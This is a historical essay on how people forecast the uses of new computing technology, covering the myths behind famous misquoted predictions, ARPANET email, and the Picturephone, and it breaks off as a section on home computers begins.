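# Forecasts of what new computing capacity would be used for: the record, the reasons for the misses, and what follows for frontier AI

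## What a forecast of use is, and the ways it can miss

In 1972 the computer engineer Gordon Bell told an audience at MIT that computers would keep getting cheaper and faster and that a whole computer would one day fit on a single chip. He was right about both. In 1996 he bet a friend that videophones would be in wide use by 2001, but by about 1999 he expected to lose.

Bell tells both stories in *The Folly of Prediction*, a talk published in 1999. The chip forecast was about machines, while the videophone bet was about what people would do with them. That makes the bet a use forecast, a prediction of the purposes a technology will serve rather than how powerful, cheap or widespread it will be. People have made use forecasts since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, usually because they had to decide what to build or pay for. Some forecasters described a use decades before anyone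 could build it, and others were right about the machines but badly wrong about the uses. Use forecasts matter again now because developers and governments are trying to work out in advance how people will use frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date), including to cause harm.

### Four kinds of forecast

People who judge old predictions about computers often run four different kinds together, and Bell's talk has examples of all of them.

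A capacity forecast predicts how much processing, storage or bandwidth a given price will buy. Bell's "cheaper and faster" is one. In 1969 a panel of experts working for the US Naval Supply Command made another, predicting large memories of about four megabytes. Capacity is the easiest of the four to extrapolate, but the forecasts can still be wrong. In the same 1972 talk, Bell predicted that chips would improve for six more years and then plateau, but a quarter of a century later the number of transistors on a chip was still doubling every 18 months.

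A capability forecast predicts what a system could be made to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way in practice. In 1960, after a year of work on computerised speech, Bell expected speech recognition to arrive by 1980. He later called it a forty-year problem.

An adoption forecast is a prediction of how many people will have a technology. Nicholas Negroponte, the head of MIT's Media Lab, predicted a billion Web users by 2000, and Bell bet him $1,000 that the Web would not have that many by the end of that year. Bell was right, as the count did not pass a billion until around 2005.

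That leaves use, which a forecaster can get wrong even after getting the other three right. The internet had been doubling in size every year, so anyone with the early figures could in principle have projected its growth. But by Bell's account nobody anticipated the World Wide Web, which sustained that growth. Bob Lucky, a vice president of the telephone research company Bellcore, asked in 1995, "If we couldn't predict the Web, what good are we?" A forecaster can also foresee a use but be wrong about the technology. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had managed American science during the war, described a desk-sized store of linked documents that he called the memex. Many people regard it as the original vision of the Web, but none of its technology turned out as he pictured it.

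### Five ways to miss

A forecast of use can miss by naming a use that never comes or by leaving out one that does. In the 1950s and 1960s, Snopes recounts, people imagined a central household computer that would prepare meals and control everyone's diet, but households have not adopted one. The planners of the ARPANET, the American research network that began running in 1969, mostly wanted it for sharing computers, but email came to make up much of its traffic.

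The other misses concern uses that the forecaster did name. The forecaster can get the size wrong, expecting a niche use that becomes an industry, or the reverse. The date can also be wrong, as it was for speech recognition. Bell thought he was usually "optimistic by a factor of two". A wrong date can ruin someone who has put money on it, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to know which uses to prepare for.

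Forecasters also misjudge users. Ken Olsen ran Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the second-largest computer maker after IBM by the early 1980s. When he finally agreed to sell a personal computer, he had industrial customers in mind and expected the most expensive of DEC's three models to sell best, according to Ahl (1984), in *Digital*. The cheapest model far outsold it. Bell, who had worked for Olsen, concluded that people should not assume they are the average user.

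### Precision and recall

Precision and recall, two standard measures in the study of search engines, can measure the first two of these misses. Precision is the share of the forecast's named uses that became important, and recall is the share of the uses that became important that the forecast had named.

Suppose a forecaster lists ten uses for a home computer. Twenty years later, four of them are important (games, letter writing, household accounts and homework), while the other six, including planning meals and cataloguing a wine cellar, have come to little. Four uses that the forecaster never thought of have also become important. The forecast's precision is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, because four of its ten uses became important. Its recall is 4 ÷ 8, or 50%, because it included four of the eight important uses.

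Improving one of these two numbers tends to worsen the other. A forecast that names only two safe uses can have perfect precision and still miss most of what happens. Adding every other idea to the list would catch more of the actual uses, but it would also add many wrong predictions.

| Invented forecaster | Uses named | Named uses that became important | Important uses in all | Precision | Recall |
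|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original list | 10 | 4 | 8 | 40% | 50% |
| A cautious one | 2 | 2 | 8 | 100% | 25% |
| A generous one | 30 | 6 | 8 | 20% | 75% |

Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the purpose. An investor who can back only two products wants precision. Someone guarding against harmful uses has more reason to want recall, because the harm may come from a use that nobody forecast.

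Both numbers depend on judgment. Someone has to decide afterwards which uses "became important", and that list sets the denominator for recall. The score also depends on how broadly uses are described. A forecaster who writes "communication" can claim e-mail, video calls and social networks as hits, while one who writes "sending typed letters by telephone line" can claim only e-mail, although the second forecast is far more specific. The date of scoring matters too. Bell's forecast of speech recognition counts as a miss in 1980 and as a hit some decades later.

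### Three famous quotations

Most people know this subject through a few quotations in which eminent people fail to see the point of computers. These quotations are poor evidence, partly because of where they come from.

The best-known example is a remark that Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly made in 1943: "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers." In *Did I.B.M. Really See a World Market "For About Five Computers"?*, Fred Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, wrote that the earliest appearance he had found was in a 1981 collection of mistaken predictions. Kevin Maney, Watson's biographer, also doubts that he said it. According to Ed Bott's *a fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (2005), Maney checked about half a dozen such sayings from the technology industry and found one that was genuine.

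IBM believes that the line garbles something Thomas Watson Jr., Watson's son, told stockholders on 28 April 1953. He was talking about the IBM 701, a scientific computer that rented for $12,000 to $18,000 a month. The company had taken a paper plan of the machine to about 20 likely customers, expecting five orders, and got 18. According to History of Computer Communications, IBM had doubled the planned rent to cover its costs, and customers still paid. So if the "five" has a documented source, it is a low sales estimate for one model, which Watson Jr. mentioned to show that orders had exceeded expectations.

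There are real remarks similar to the one people attribute to Watson. Lord Bowden, who joined the British computer maker Ferranti in 1950, recalled in a 1969 lecture that the mathematician Douglas Hartree had told him three machines then under construction would do all the calculations the country would ever need (quoted in Landau, 2008, *Three digital computers*). Bowden said that Hartree used to tell the story against himself. The American computer pioneer Howard Aiken did once say that one or two computers would be enough, but Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, established that he meant enough for one special kind of use. Both men seem to have been thinking of computers as tools for scientific calculation.

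The origin of the Olsen quotation is less clear. In the usual version, he told the World Future Society in Boston in 1977, "There is no reason for any individual to have a computer in his home." Shapiro could find no record of it from around 1977. Garson O'Toole, who investigates the origins of quotations, traced its popularity to the 1984 book *The Experts Speak*, another collection of expert blunders. O'Toole (2016) points out in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote* that the book's only source was a 1982 interview with David Ahl, a former DEC employee whose own plan for a personal computer had failed for lack of Olsen's support.

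Ahl had a grievance, but he was there, and he published a more careful account in 1984. In that account, Olsen looked at two prototype personal computers at a committee meeting in May 1974 and could not see why a person would want his own machine when he could easily use a PDP-10, a powerful DEC computer that many people shared over telephone lines. His objection was reasoned and did not mention the home. Olsen said much later that he had kept terminals at home almost from the start, that his wife played Scrabble on them, and that he had been mocking the idea of a computer that ran the household, down to the contents of the refrigerator. Snopes accepts this explanation and classes the quotation as a legend. The explanation calls for some caution, because Olsen gave it in 2000, long after the personal computer had hurt his company, and Bell also reports that Olsen saw no market for home computers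 in 1977. Olsen probably did underrate the personal computer, but the quotation that made him famous for it is unreliable.

Bill Gates is supposed to have said in 1981 that "640K ought to be enough for anybody", referring to the 640 kilobytes of memory available to programs on the first IBM PC. Gates denies it. "I've said some stupid things and some wrong things, but not that," he told an interviewer, as quoted in ABC News' *The Quotable Bill Gates* (2008). O'Toole found nearly the famous wording in the trade paper *InfoWorld* for 1 January 1990. Shapiro (2010), in *Quote*, found an earlier *InfoWorld* editorial, from April 1985, that reports Gates saying of the limit, "we thought nobody would ever need that much memory". A reader's comment on Imran On Tech (2007) points to a recorded talk from 1989 in which, by the commenter's account, Gates said much the same. Most likely, Gates once held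 roughly this belief and later admitted it had been wrong, and other people then turned the admission into a forecast.

Even if all three sayings were genuine, we would learn little from them about forecasting uses. Watson's would be a forecast of adoption. Gates's is about how much capacity people would need, and only implies a guess about uses. Olsen's comes closest to a forecast of use, but it is a denial that names no uses, so its recall is zero and its precision is undefined.

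### How collections of howlers select for failure

Editors looking for mistakes compiled the 1981 and 1984 books, so the books cannot show how often forecasts failed. Suppose experts made a thousand forecasts about computers and a hundred were laughably wrong. An editor who prints those hundred produces the same book whether the other nine hundred were excellent or merely dull. The reader sees a failure rate of 100% and cannot work out the true one.

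Quotations become less accurate as they are retold. Speakers like a short sentence from a famous person, so they drop qualifications and credit anonymous remarks to well-known names. One slide on the website of USENIX, an association of computing professionals, quotes Watson, Olsen and Gates with dates and job titles but no sources. Bell repeated the Watson line as fact in a talk about the history of prediction, though he added that it would have held true for about ten years. Snopes suggests that audiences enjoy these stories because they imply that great people were foolish and perhaps only lucky. IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* reports that Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho read the published forecasts from the mid-1940s to 1964 and concluded that the Watson quotation gives a misleading picture of what experts expected.

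Admirers of visionaries introduce the opposite bias. They remember Bush's memex and forget the essays from the same years that came to nothing.

A dated forecast that gives its reasons is more useful than any of these, even when it is sceptical. Elon University has one by Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, from *Wired* in 1994. Hillis thought that owning a home computer was "kind of like having your own home electric generator", because people want their data at the office and on the plane, and the home is a poor place to keep it. Hundreds of millions of households bought computers anyway, but many now keep their photographs and mail in distant data centres, much as he argued. Researchers can score the parts of a forecast like that separately. Complete lists of forecasts drawn up in advance are more useful still, because researchers can score every item,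 hits and misses alike.

### Complements and the killer application

Olsen seems to have made another prediction, this time with a reason. In about 1983, according to a snippet of *Business Week* that O'Toole had not yet checked on paper, he said that "the personal computer will fall flat on its face in business" because users wanted to share files. Users did want to share files, and a personal computer could not do that without a network. The network was a complement, which is something else a use needs before it works. A complement can also be software, a second device, a skill, a law, or enough other people with the same equipment. A videophone, for example, is no use to its only owner. Olsen's forecast failed because office networks spread and let personal computers share files.

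DEC then ran into the same problem. Its Professional computer, which cost $8,500 and up, came out with very little software and, in Ahl's words, "fell flat on its face in the market". The telephone companies' mistake was more purely one of timing. In 1981 Irwin Dorros of AT&T expected ISDN, a digital telephone line for both voice and data, to be everywhere by 1985. According to Bell, there was no need for such a network at the time. By the time people had computers to connect, the line was 10 to 20 times too slow for video.

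Occasionally one use, called a killer application, is so valuable that people buy the technology for it. The standard example is VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program released for the Apple II computer in 1979. Customers paid about $100 for the program and $2,000 or more for the machine to run it on. Precision and recall don't reflect such differences in value because they count every use equally. Someone who had foreseen all but the spreadsheet among ten important uses for the Apple II would have a recall of 90% but would have missed the reason many offices bought the machine.

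## Expectations for the first computers, 1943 to 1967

The first large automatic calculators started work 35 years before VisiCalc, and their designers wanted them to solve equations. Howard Aiken conceived the Harvard Mark I because he was stuck on nonlinear differential equations. Many of these have no formula for a solution, and approximating one takes so many additions and multiplications that a person working by hand is too slow and makes mistakes. IBM built the Mark I, and in March 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann began using it to check whether implosion could detonate an atomic bomb. ENIAC, the first programmable, general-purpose electronic computer, followed in 1945. John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert had designed it to calculate artillery tables.

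According to Harvard Magazine (1999), Aiken liked to see numbers coming out every day and did not enjoy making tools for other people. His remark that one or two computers would be enough fits that outlook. Cohen traced the remark to one special kind of use, and people retelling it have since put the figure anywhere from two to a dozen.

It was also "not at all obvious in 1946" that a computer could work on anything except numbers, Paul Ceruzzi writes in his history *Reckoners*. He credits the change in thinking to the pioneers' discussions of the stored program, a design that keeps a machine's instructions in the same memory as its data. Such a machine can read and alter its own instructions, so it is already working on something other than numbers.

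### Why a few machines seemed enough

People who thought of the computer as a very fast calculator could underestimate the demand for it by counting only the calculations already done by hand. This would leave out calculations nobody had attempted because they would take years, and everything people did not yet think of as calculation. In 1946 the British mathematician Douglas Hartree said that the new machines were making one field of human activity 1,000 times faster. At that speed, a country with 3,000 people calculating by hand would seem to need only three machines.

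Simon Lavington's *Early British Computers* describes how some government scientists wanted a national centre for machine calculation at the end of the war, which led to a new Mathematics Division at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in 1945. Alan Turing designed the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE) there. His employers expected this one machine to meet the computing needs of "the whole country", according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, while Turing was more interested in modelling the brain. *Machine with a Memory*, a January 1947 newspaper story by a London reporter, said the £125,000 machine would solve "the most abstruse problems". When Manchester University applied for money to build its own computer in 1946, the NPL's director, Sir Charles Darwin, opposed the grant because he thought the ACE would be sufficient.

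Hartree supported the grant that Manchester received. His views are harder to sum up than the famous remark about three machines suggests. In his 1946 inaugural lecture at Cambridge he mentioned economic, medical and sociological problems that required too much computing for anyone to study. The same year, according to Physics Today's *Douglas Hartree*, he called the implications of the ACE "so vast that we cannot conceive how they will affect our civilisation". In 1947 he invited J. Lyons & Co., a catering firm that wanted help with its accounts, to meet the Cambridge computer builders. Lyons went on to develop LEO, the first computer for commercial business work. People date the remark about three machines to 1950, and in one version Hartree added only that there ought to be a computer in Scotland too. If that date is right, he left businesses out of his count even though he had already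 seen a business use at first hand.

Others in the 1940s predicted uses better. Trevor Pearcey, who built one of the first stored-program computers in Australia, wrote in 1948 that an automatic encyclopaedia might one day run over the telephone or teleprinter network. The first customers for UNIVAC, an early American commercial computer, were organisations that already had enormous amounts of routine paperwork, rather than scientists. The Independent's *Cleaning up with Univacs* lists them as the US Census Bureau, the market-research firm A. C. Nielsen and the Prudential insurance company. By 1951 the Prudential employed 600 people to run punched-card machines, which sort and add up records coded as holes in cards.

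### The published record, 1945 to 1964

Schnaars and Carvalho (2004), in *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, used the published forecasts to compare two accounts. In the familiar one, forecasters guessed too low because nobody foresaw the potential of computers. The other is based on the record of new products in general, for which market forecasts mostly turn out far too high.

They found some support for each account, at different times. The IT History Society's summary of the paper describes a pessimistic phase in the 1940s, a wildly optimistic one in the 1950s and a realistic one from 1958 onward. They concluded that it was only before 1950 that experts failed to foresee how computers would change people's lives. After that, expectations rose sharply, and forecasters escaped embarrassment only because sales did too.

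This is the best available corrective to the Watson quotation, but it shows less foresight than it first appears to. If the optimists of the 1950s were right mainly because computers, unlike most products, lived up to the excitement, their method was no better than that of people who overestimated other products. High sales also show that the forecasters were right about adoption, but not that buyers used the machines as expected. To judge that, we need to know what the computers were used for.

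### Giant brains and payrolls

The best-known optimist was Edmund Berkeley, an expert on office methods in insurance who wrote the first book about electronic computers for a general audience. Berkeley (1949), in *Giant brains; or, Machines that think*, compared the relief that computers would bring to the mind with what printing had done for writing. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, picks out six of the uses in the book in a column for Communications of the ACM, *We Have Never Been Digital*:

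- lawnmowers that work by themselves
- automatic translation
- machine dictation
- machines that recognise printed characters
- a cooking machine that follows program tapes
- a system that makes every page of every book available by machine

The cooking machine has had little success. The other five exist, and all but the lawnmower are part of everyday life for many people, although no system yet holds every book. Counting generously, that is a precision of five out of six, or 83%. But Haigh chose examples that still sound fresh, so the precision of everything Berkeley proposed is probably lower. Berkeley was also very early, since translation and dictation took about half a century to become good enough for ordinary use.

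Businesses in the 1950s heard more immediate promises. Haigh (2001), in *The Chromium-Plated Tabulator*, follows large American companies from 1954 to 1958, when they bought their first computers, and separates two claims that salesmen and consultants made. The first was that computers would replace clerks and save a great deal of money. In 1951 the head of methods at Shell Oil wrote that paperwork might disappear entirely. The second was that computers would change how managers made decisions, through operations research (the mathematical analysis of how to run an organisation). The pitch was often urgent. W. B. Worthington of Hughes Aircraft warned in 1953 that the first firm in each industry to work "in milliseconds" would far outperform the rest, and that few could risk giving it a five-year lead.

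General Electric, the first private company to buy a UNIVAC, became the model for business use of computers. In 1954 the *Harvard Business Review* published the company's account of putting its payroll on the machine. According to the article, the computer could pay for itself by handling the payroll for just 5,000 employees in two hours a day. The editors thought historians might one day date a "second industrial revolution" from the installation. In 1955 Peter Laubach, a member of a Harvard group studying office computers, estimated that at most a dozen were being used for business administration and that only two or three of those were in full operation.

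Companies ordered hundreds of machines anyway, often without a settled use for them. The consultant Richard Canning complained that he too often heard from firms that had chosen a model but were "not just sure how" they would use it. Most buyers did carry out a feasibility study to weigh a computer's cost against its savings, but nobody had the figures this required. Estimates of how long a program would take to run were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten, and many firms treated programming as a one-time cost. In 1956 Howard Levin worked through the usual estimates and found that buying a computer made sense if it lasted ten years but not if it lasted five. By the end of the decade, the rapid growth in capacity that excited buyers had also undermined the case for buying, because transistor machines had made the whole first generation obsolete.

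Firms also saved less on clerks than they had hoped. Later studies found that they could do without at most a quarter of the clerks in the departments they automated, and sometimes none, because the work was much less routine than the planners had assumed.

A 1957 survey by the National Office Management Association found that half of firms with more than 5,000 office workers had at least one large computer. Of the computers in use, 56% ran engineering calculations, 38% payroll and 38% inventory control. The older punched-card machines were mainly used for sales statistics, payroll and inventory. Computers in the office therefore mostly did the same work as punched-card machines, faster and, Haigh thinks, almost certainly at higher cost.

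Payroll was a sensible choice for a firm awaiting an expensive computer. The work recurred every week, followed the same rules each time and involved enough arithmetic to be slow by hand. Much of the data was already on punched cards, which the staff knew how to handle. Better management decisions, by contrast, would have needed specialists whom most firms did not employ and reorganisations that managers would have fought over. One company the Harvard group examined took a consultant's advice to mechanise its existing system unchanged, on the grounds that its clerks already had enough to adapt to.

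Adoption still outran almost everyone's expectations. Annual shipments of computer hardware in the United States rose from about $10 million to $250 million in the first four years of business computing. The medium-sized IBM 650, which IBM had designed to work alongside punched-card equipment, did the most to spread computers. Even Berkeley, the most famous enthusiast for computers, underestimated the market just as the wildly optimistic phase was ending. In May 1957, according to Ptak, he published a market survey that pointed to sales of $400 million to $750 million over roughly the next five years. Five years of shipments at the 1958 level would have brought $1.25 billion. Only about 200 of the 2,200 people who received his form had replied, so the survey was a weak basis for any total.

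### Moore's list of 1965

Gordon Moore, the head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, based his expectations on the price of parts. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) is famous for its forecast of capacity, but it opens with a list of uses for integrated circuits, which are complete electronic circuits on a single piece of silicon. Moore expected them to lead to home computers, automatic controls for cars and "personal portable communications equipment". He also listed telephone switching and data processing, and thought the circuits might transform radar.

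His reasoning began with the cost of one component, such as a transistor. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them. But a crowded chip is more likely to have a fault, and the maker has to throw faulty chips away. Suppose, with invented figures, that any chip costs $10 to make:

| Components on the chip | Share of chips that work | Cost per working component |
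|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $10 ÷ 10 = $1.00 |
| 50 | 80% | $10 ÷ 40 = $0.25 |
| 100 | 20% | $10 ÷ 20 = $0.50 |

In 1965 Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on a chip with 50 components, and he observed that this number was rising quickly as manufacturing improved. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that he drew a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 65,000 components in 1975. That is a doubling every year, which over ten years takes a chip from about 64 components to 65,000. He also expected the cost of each component to fall by nine-tenths by 1970.

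Moore then asked what electronics could do at that price that other techniques did badly or not at all. Nearly everything on his list was a cheaper, smaller or more reliable version of something people already wanted. They had watches, cars, telephones and two-way radios, and businesses had computers. Military buyers were already paying for integrated circuits because they were small, light and reliable, and the Apollo programme had shown that they worked. Moore had to guess when the parts would be cheap enough for a portable radio, not whether anyone would want one. The uses Berkeley predicted depended on programs that nobody knew how to write in 1949, which is probably the main reason they took so much longer.

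Moore also considered the other technology a new product would need. He wrote that the electronic wristwatch needed "only a display" to be feasible, and such watches were on sale within about seven years. He was less sure about the home, where he expected computers "or at least terminals connected to a central computer". The hedge was reasonable because many enthusiasts at the time expected people to share large machines remotely.

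Every use that Moore named became important, so his precision is close to 100%. This is partly because he named kinds of equipment, not what people would do with them. "Home computers" counts as a hit whatever people use them for, and he suggested no household uses in his article. His recall is therefore much lower if we count activities instead of devices. He probably also misjudged the relative sizes of the markets, since he saw the "biggest potential" in large systems, but personal computers and mobile phones became bigger businesses than mainframes.

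Moore's list of uses is remembered because of the same bias as Bush's memex. The trend in components continued for decades, which made Moore famous and his list well known as a result. The hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 are a fairer test, because later researchers have scored them item by item.

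## Computer networks and the picture telephone, 1964 to 1981

In October 1967, the same year as Kahn and Wiener's list, Lawrence Roberts published the first plan for the ARPANET. Roberts managed the project for the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the part of the US Defense Department that paid for much of the country's computer research. He wanted researchers to be able to use one another's computers, but the network became popular for electronic mail, a use he had played down. Meanwhile AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, was preparing to sell a telephone with a screen. It invested heavily in a single use, letting callers see each other, and hardly anyone bought the telephone.

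### A network for sharing computers

In the 1960s a program written for one make of computer usually would not run on another, so each computer centre had to recreate the software and data it wanted. ARPA estimated in 1969 that this duplication more than doubled what the country spent on software, according to *A History of the ARPANET* (1981), the official history by Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the Massachusetts firm that built and ran the ARPANET. With a network, a researcher could instead log in to the distant machine where the program already worked.

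Roberts did consider messages in his 1967 paper, in a passage quoted by Shoch (2023) in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 45, Issue 38*. He wrote that people had usually built earlier networks to balance work between computers or to handle messages between people. His own network could carry messages too, he wrote, but this was "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers". In 1971 *The ARPA Network*, an article on the project, still described hardware sharing as "probably the first activity within the network".

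The written version of Roberts's January 1986 conference talk, *The ARPANET and Computer Networks*, lists five reasons "given at that time" for building the network: balancing loads, electronic mail, and remote access to data, to programs and to whole computers. The 1967 paper discusses all five, but Roberts left out that he had dismissed electronic mail, so it now looks like one of the network's original purposes.

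Others then repeated his version. *Email Innovation Timeline* (Feinler and Vittal, 2022) has an entry for October 1967 headed "Email is offered as one rationale for the ARPANET", and cites the 1986 talk as its source. *The Evolution of ARPANET email* (Hardy, 1996) makes the opposite mistake and claims that the planners never considered email a viable use, although Roberts had considered it and misjudged how big it would be.

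Official papers are also an imperfect guide to what planners expected, because planners had to use them to justify the spending. Stephen Lukasik, ARPA's director in the early 1970s, later recalled that Defense Department auditors had reprimanded the agency for building a communication system, which was another agency's job. Planners therefore had some reason to keep quiet about messages. But several later admitted they had been surprised. Frank Heart, who led the BBN team, said that people thought mail was nice but nobody imagined the excitement it would cause.

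People did use the network as planned. In 1973 Roberts surveyed its users and worked out that their computing would have cost three times as much without it. Some projects had no computer of their own and used one across the country, and others ran large numerical problems on the ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer that few could have afforded alone.

Roberts had expected computers to exchange programs and data with each other, but he found that most people only wanted to connect a terminal to a distant machine. BBN reported that programs were slow to start using other programs remotely, and that it was almost impossible to keep an up-to-date catalogue of what each site offered. By the mid-1980s Roberts did all his own computing on microcomputers and wrote that he could no longer save anything by using remote machines for processing power. Cheaper processing had helped to make the network affordable,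 but it had also removed much of the original reason for it.

Roberts also misjudged how soon the network would fill. Early in 1973 he calculated that traffic between sites was growing tenfold every ten months and would fill the network in nine months. Soon afterwards growth slowed to a doubling every 20 months. The network still had room, but BBN's best guess was that its popular computers had filled up, so new remote users could not get useful service from them.

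### From one machine to many

People were already sending mail by computer when Roberts wrote his plan. From the early 1960s, time-sharing systems let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals. Multicians' *mail history* describes the one at MIT, which had hundreds of registered users by 1965. That summer two programmers there, Tom Van Vleck and Noel Morris, wrote a command called MAIL for it. The sender created a file of up to 2,592 characters and addressed it to another user, who saw a notice of new mail at the next login. Other time-sharing systems had similar programs by the end of the decade. All of these programs carried mail only between people with accounts on the same computer.

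In 1971 Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at BBN, extended electronic mail to other machines by joining two existing programs. SNDMSG added a typed message to the end of another user's mailbox file on the same machine, and CPYNET copied files across the network. The combined program used CPYNET's method to add messages to mailbox files on other machines. The sender typed the recipient's name, the @ sign and the name of the computer. Tomlinson called the first message forgettable, and in his second he told other users that network mail existed and how to address it.

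He had written the program for TENEX, BBN's operating system for the PDP-10. Nine of the 24 sites planned for March 1972 had a PDP-10, so many users could have mail without buying or building anything.

The early email software was poor. *Email History* (Hafner and Lyon, 2009) reports that messages came out of the printer in one continuous stream and that there was no reply function. Users improved the software themselves. Roberts wrote a program that let him choose which message to read, and in 1974 John Vittal released MSG, which could reply to and forward messages. ARPA had no plan for any of this, and a researcher quoted by Hardy wrote in 1976 that the birth of the service had been "unplanned, unanticipated, and unsupported".

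### How much of the traffic was mail

Many histories cite the same figure to show how quickly email succeeded. In Hafner and Lyon's version, Lukasik commissioned a study in 1973 that found that mail made up three-quarters of all ARPANET traffic. The historian Thomas Haigh described his search for the study in *Was email really already 75% of ARPANET traffic by 1973?* (Haigh, 2020). The closest he and his correspondents came was a 2011 article by Lukasik, who dated the study to 1974 and credited it to MITRE, a research organisation that works for the government. Nobody in the exchange had seen the study. Partridge had earlier said in *questions on arpane* (Partridge, 2004) that he believed the figure but could not remember how anyone had collected it.

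It is also unclear what the three-quarters would be a share of. The network cut everything into packets of up to 128 characters. Someone using a distant computer over the network could send a separate packet for each keystroke, so 1,000 typed characters might take 1,000 packets, while the same text sent as mail would fit into about eight. Mail could therefore be a large share of the characters and a tiny share of the packets.

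Three veterans of the network told Haigh that by the end of 1973 mail probably made up most of the bytes, though perhaps not most of the packets. But Robert Kahn, who helped design the network at BBN, says in History of Computer Communications' *Early Surprises* that mail probably accounted for the most actions by users, while other activities may have sent more bits. BBN's traffic figures do not list mail separately. Mail was clearly very popular by the mid-1970s, but the 75% figure is a recollection of a study that nobody can produce, so it should not be quoted as a measurement for 1973.

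### Why mail succeeded

In its history of the ARPANET, finished in January 1978 and reissued in 1981, BBN called the success of network mail the "largest single surprise" of the programme. One of BBN's engineers had written the mail program, so the company had reason to praise mail, but it had no reason to pretend to be surprised.

BBN thought the reasons for network mail's popularity were easy to see with hindsight. Letters took days. Telephone calls reached people only if they were at their desks and free, and officials had piles of slips asking them to return calls. Telephoning ten people in different places within a short time was practically impossible. A network user could write to any number of people at any hour, and the recipients only had to get into the habit of checking their mailboxes. BBN added that the ARPANET already had a large enough group of people who wanted to communicate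 and who travelled a lot.

In 1978 J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who had first promoted the idea of a network at ARPA, and Albert Vezza gave some social reasons, which Hardy quotes. People could send a short, badly typed message, even to a senior person, without causing offence. A message needed no small talk, unlike a telephone call, and it left a record.

Nearly all of this was already true in 1967. Letters were slow and busy people were hard to reach then too, and MIT's users had been sending each other mail for two years. The planners could not have learned from MIT how much more useful mail becomes when it reaches people in other cities. Cost also mattered. ARPA gave its contractors free use of the network for years, and BBN thought this had let them experiment without justifying each use. ARPA's managers also took up mail early, so anyone who depended on the agency for money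 had a good reason to read it.

After the network succeeded, people described its original goal differently. In their 1978 paper, Licklider and Vezza wrote that "the sharing of information is the most important type of resource sharing". By that definition the planners had been right to forecast resource sharing, but Licklider's early papers had used the term to mean sharing memory and programs. Anyone scoring the forecast today has to use the 1960s meaning.

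BBN made its own forecast in the same history. It had "little doubt" that network mail would sweep the country and transform communication in government and business, but warned that this would not happen overnight because people first needed terminals. The forecast was right about the use and the main thing it depended on. BBN based it on watching several thousand people at work rather than on reasoning from what the network could do.

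### What Licklider and Taylor foresaw

Licklider and Robert Taylor had already predicted in "The Computer as a Communication Device", published in April 1968, that within a few years people would communicate "more effectively through a machine than face to face". Licklider had been the first head of ARPA's computing office, and Taylor was running it when the ARPANET project began. They expected online communities "not of common location, but of common interest", and subscription services for investment guidance, tax advice, news of the subscriber's own field and announcements of events.

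All of these services now exist, so the paper predicted uses much better than the official plan did. It was less exact about mail. Dave Crocker, who worked on early email standards, points out that the paper never explicitly describes one person sending a message to another. Licklider and Taylor thought letters and telegrams would disappear because people would link their files instead. They also predicted, perhaps as a joke, that unemployment would vanish for ever because the network would need everyone in the world to debug it. The paper's "a few years" was far too short, since most of the public had none of these services until the 1990s or later.

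Their forecast had little effect on what ARPA said it was building. Two months later, in June 1968, Roberts's formal programme plan was titled "Resource Sharing Computer Networks". The same office had both a good forecast and a poor one, and it used the poor one to justify the project.

### The Picturephone

AT&T showed its picture telephone, the Picturephone, at the New York World's Fair in 1964. In June that year it opened public booths in New York, Washington and Chicago, where a three-minute call cost between $16 and $27. Both callers had to go to a booth, and few people used the service.

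The company redesigned the set for office desks and launched it in Pittsburgh in the summer of 1970, with 38 sets at eight companies. A set cost $160 a month, including 30 minutes of calls, and each further minute cost 25 cents. AT&T's executives expected a million sets to be in use by 1980. The number peaked at 453 early in 1973. Most of those were in Chicago, and by mid-1974 only five sets remained in Pittsburgh.

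The price was high partly because one Picturephone call used about as much capacity on a long-distance digital line as 96 ordinary calls. The small screen was too coarse to show a full page of typing, which ruled out one of the more obvious office uses.

AT&T's pricing made things worse for a service with few subscribers. A firm that used only its 30 included minutes paid more than $5 a minute. One that talked for 300 minutes would have paid $160 plus $0.25 for each of the 270 extra minutes, a total of $227.50, or about 76 cents a minute. But a firm could only talk that much if the people it dealt with had sets, and the first customers in Pittsburgh could each call at most 37 others. ARPANET users, by contrast, already had terminals for other work, their colleagues were already connected, and a message cost them nothing.

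A. Michael Noll, who had worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, argued in *Anatomy of a Failure* (1992) that the picture telephone failed because most people saw little benefit in seeing the person they were talking to, and many did not want to be seen. If he is right, AT&T misjudged what people wanted, and a lower price would not have saved it.

In *Picturephone and the Information Age* (2003), the historian Kenneth Lipartito objected that this kind of explanation treats failure as built into the device, when the outcome also depended on AT&T's choices, its regulators and other developments in computing and communications. The company's engineers saw the Picturephone both as a way to see faces and as a step towards a network that would carry speech, pictures and data, as later networks did.

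If the picture telephone failed because people did not want to be seen, cheap video calling should have failed too, but it became common once phones and laptops came with cameras and a call cost nothing extra. That favours Lipartito's account over Noll's, and it suggests that AT&T was wrong about the date and the price more than about the use. Noll was still partly right, because many people choose to call without a picture even when the picture is free.

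## Computers in the home, 1969 to 1995

For Christmas 1969, the department store Neiman-Marcus offered a minicomputer, the Honeywell 316, as a kitchen appliance. The $10,600 price included a built-in cutting board, a cookbook, an apron and a two-week programming course. The cook would have had to operate it using binary switches and lights. The 316 was the successor to the Honeywell 516, which connected the first ARPANET site to the network that year.

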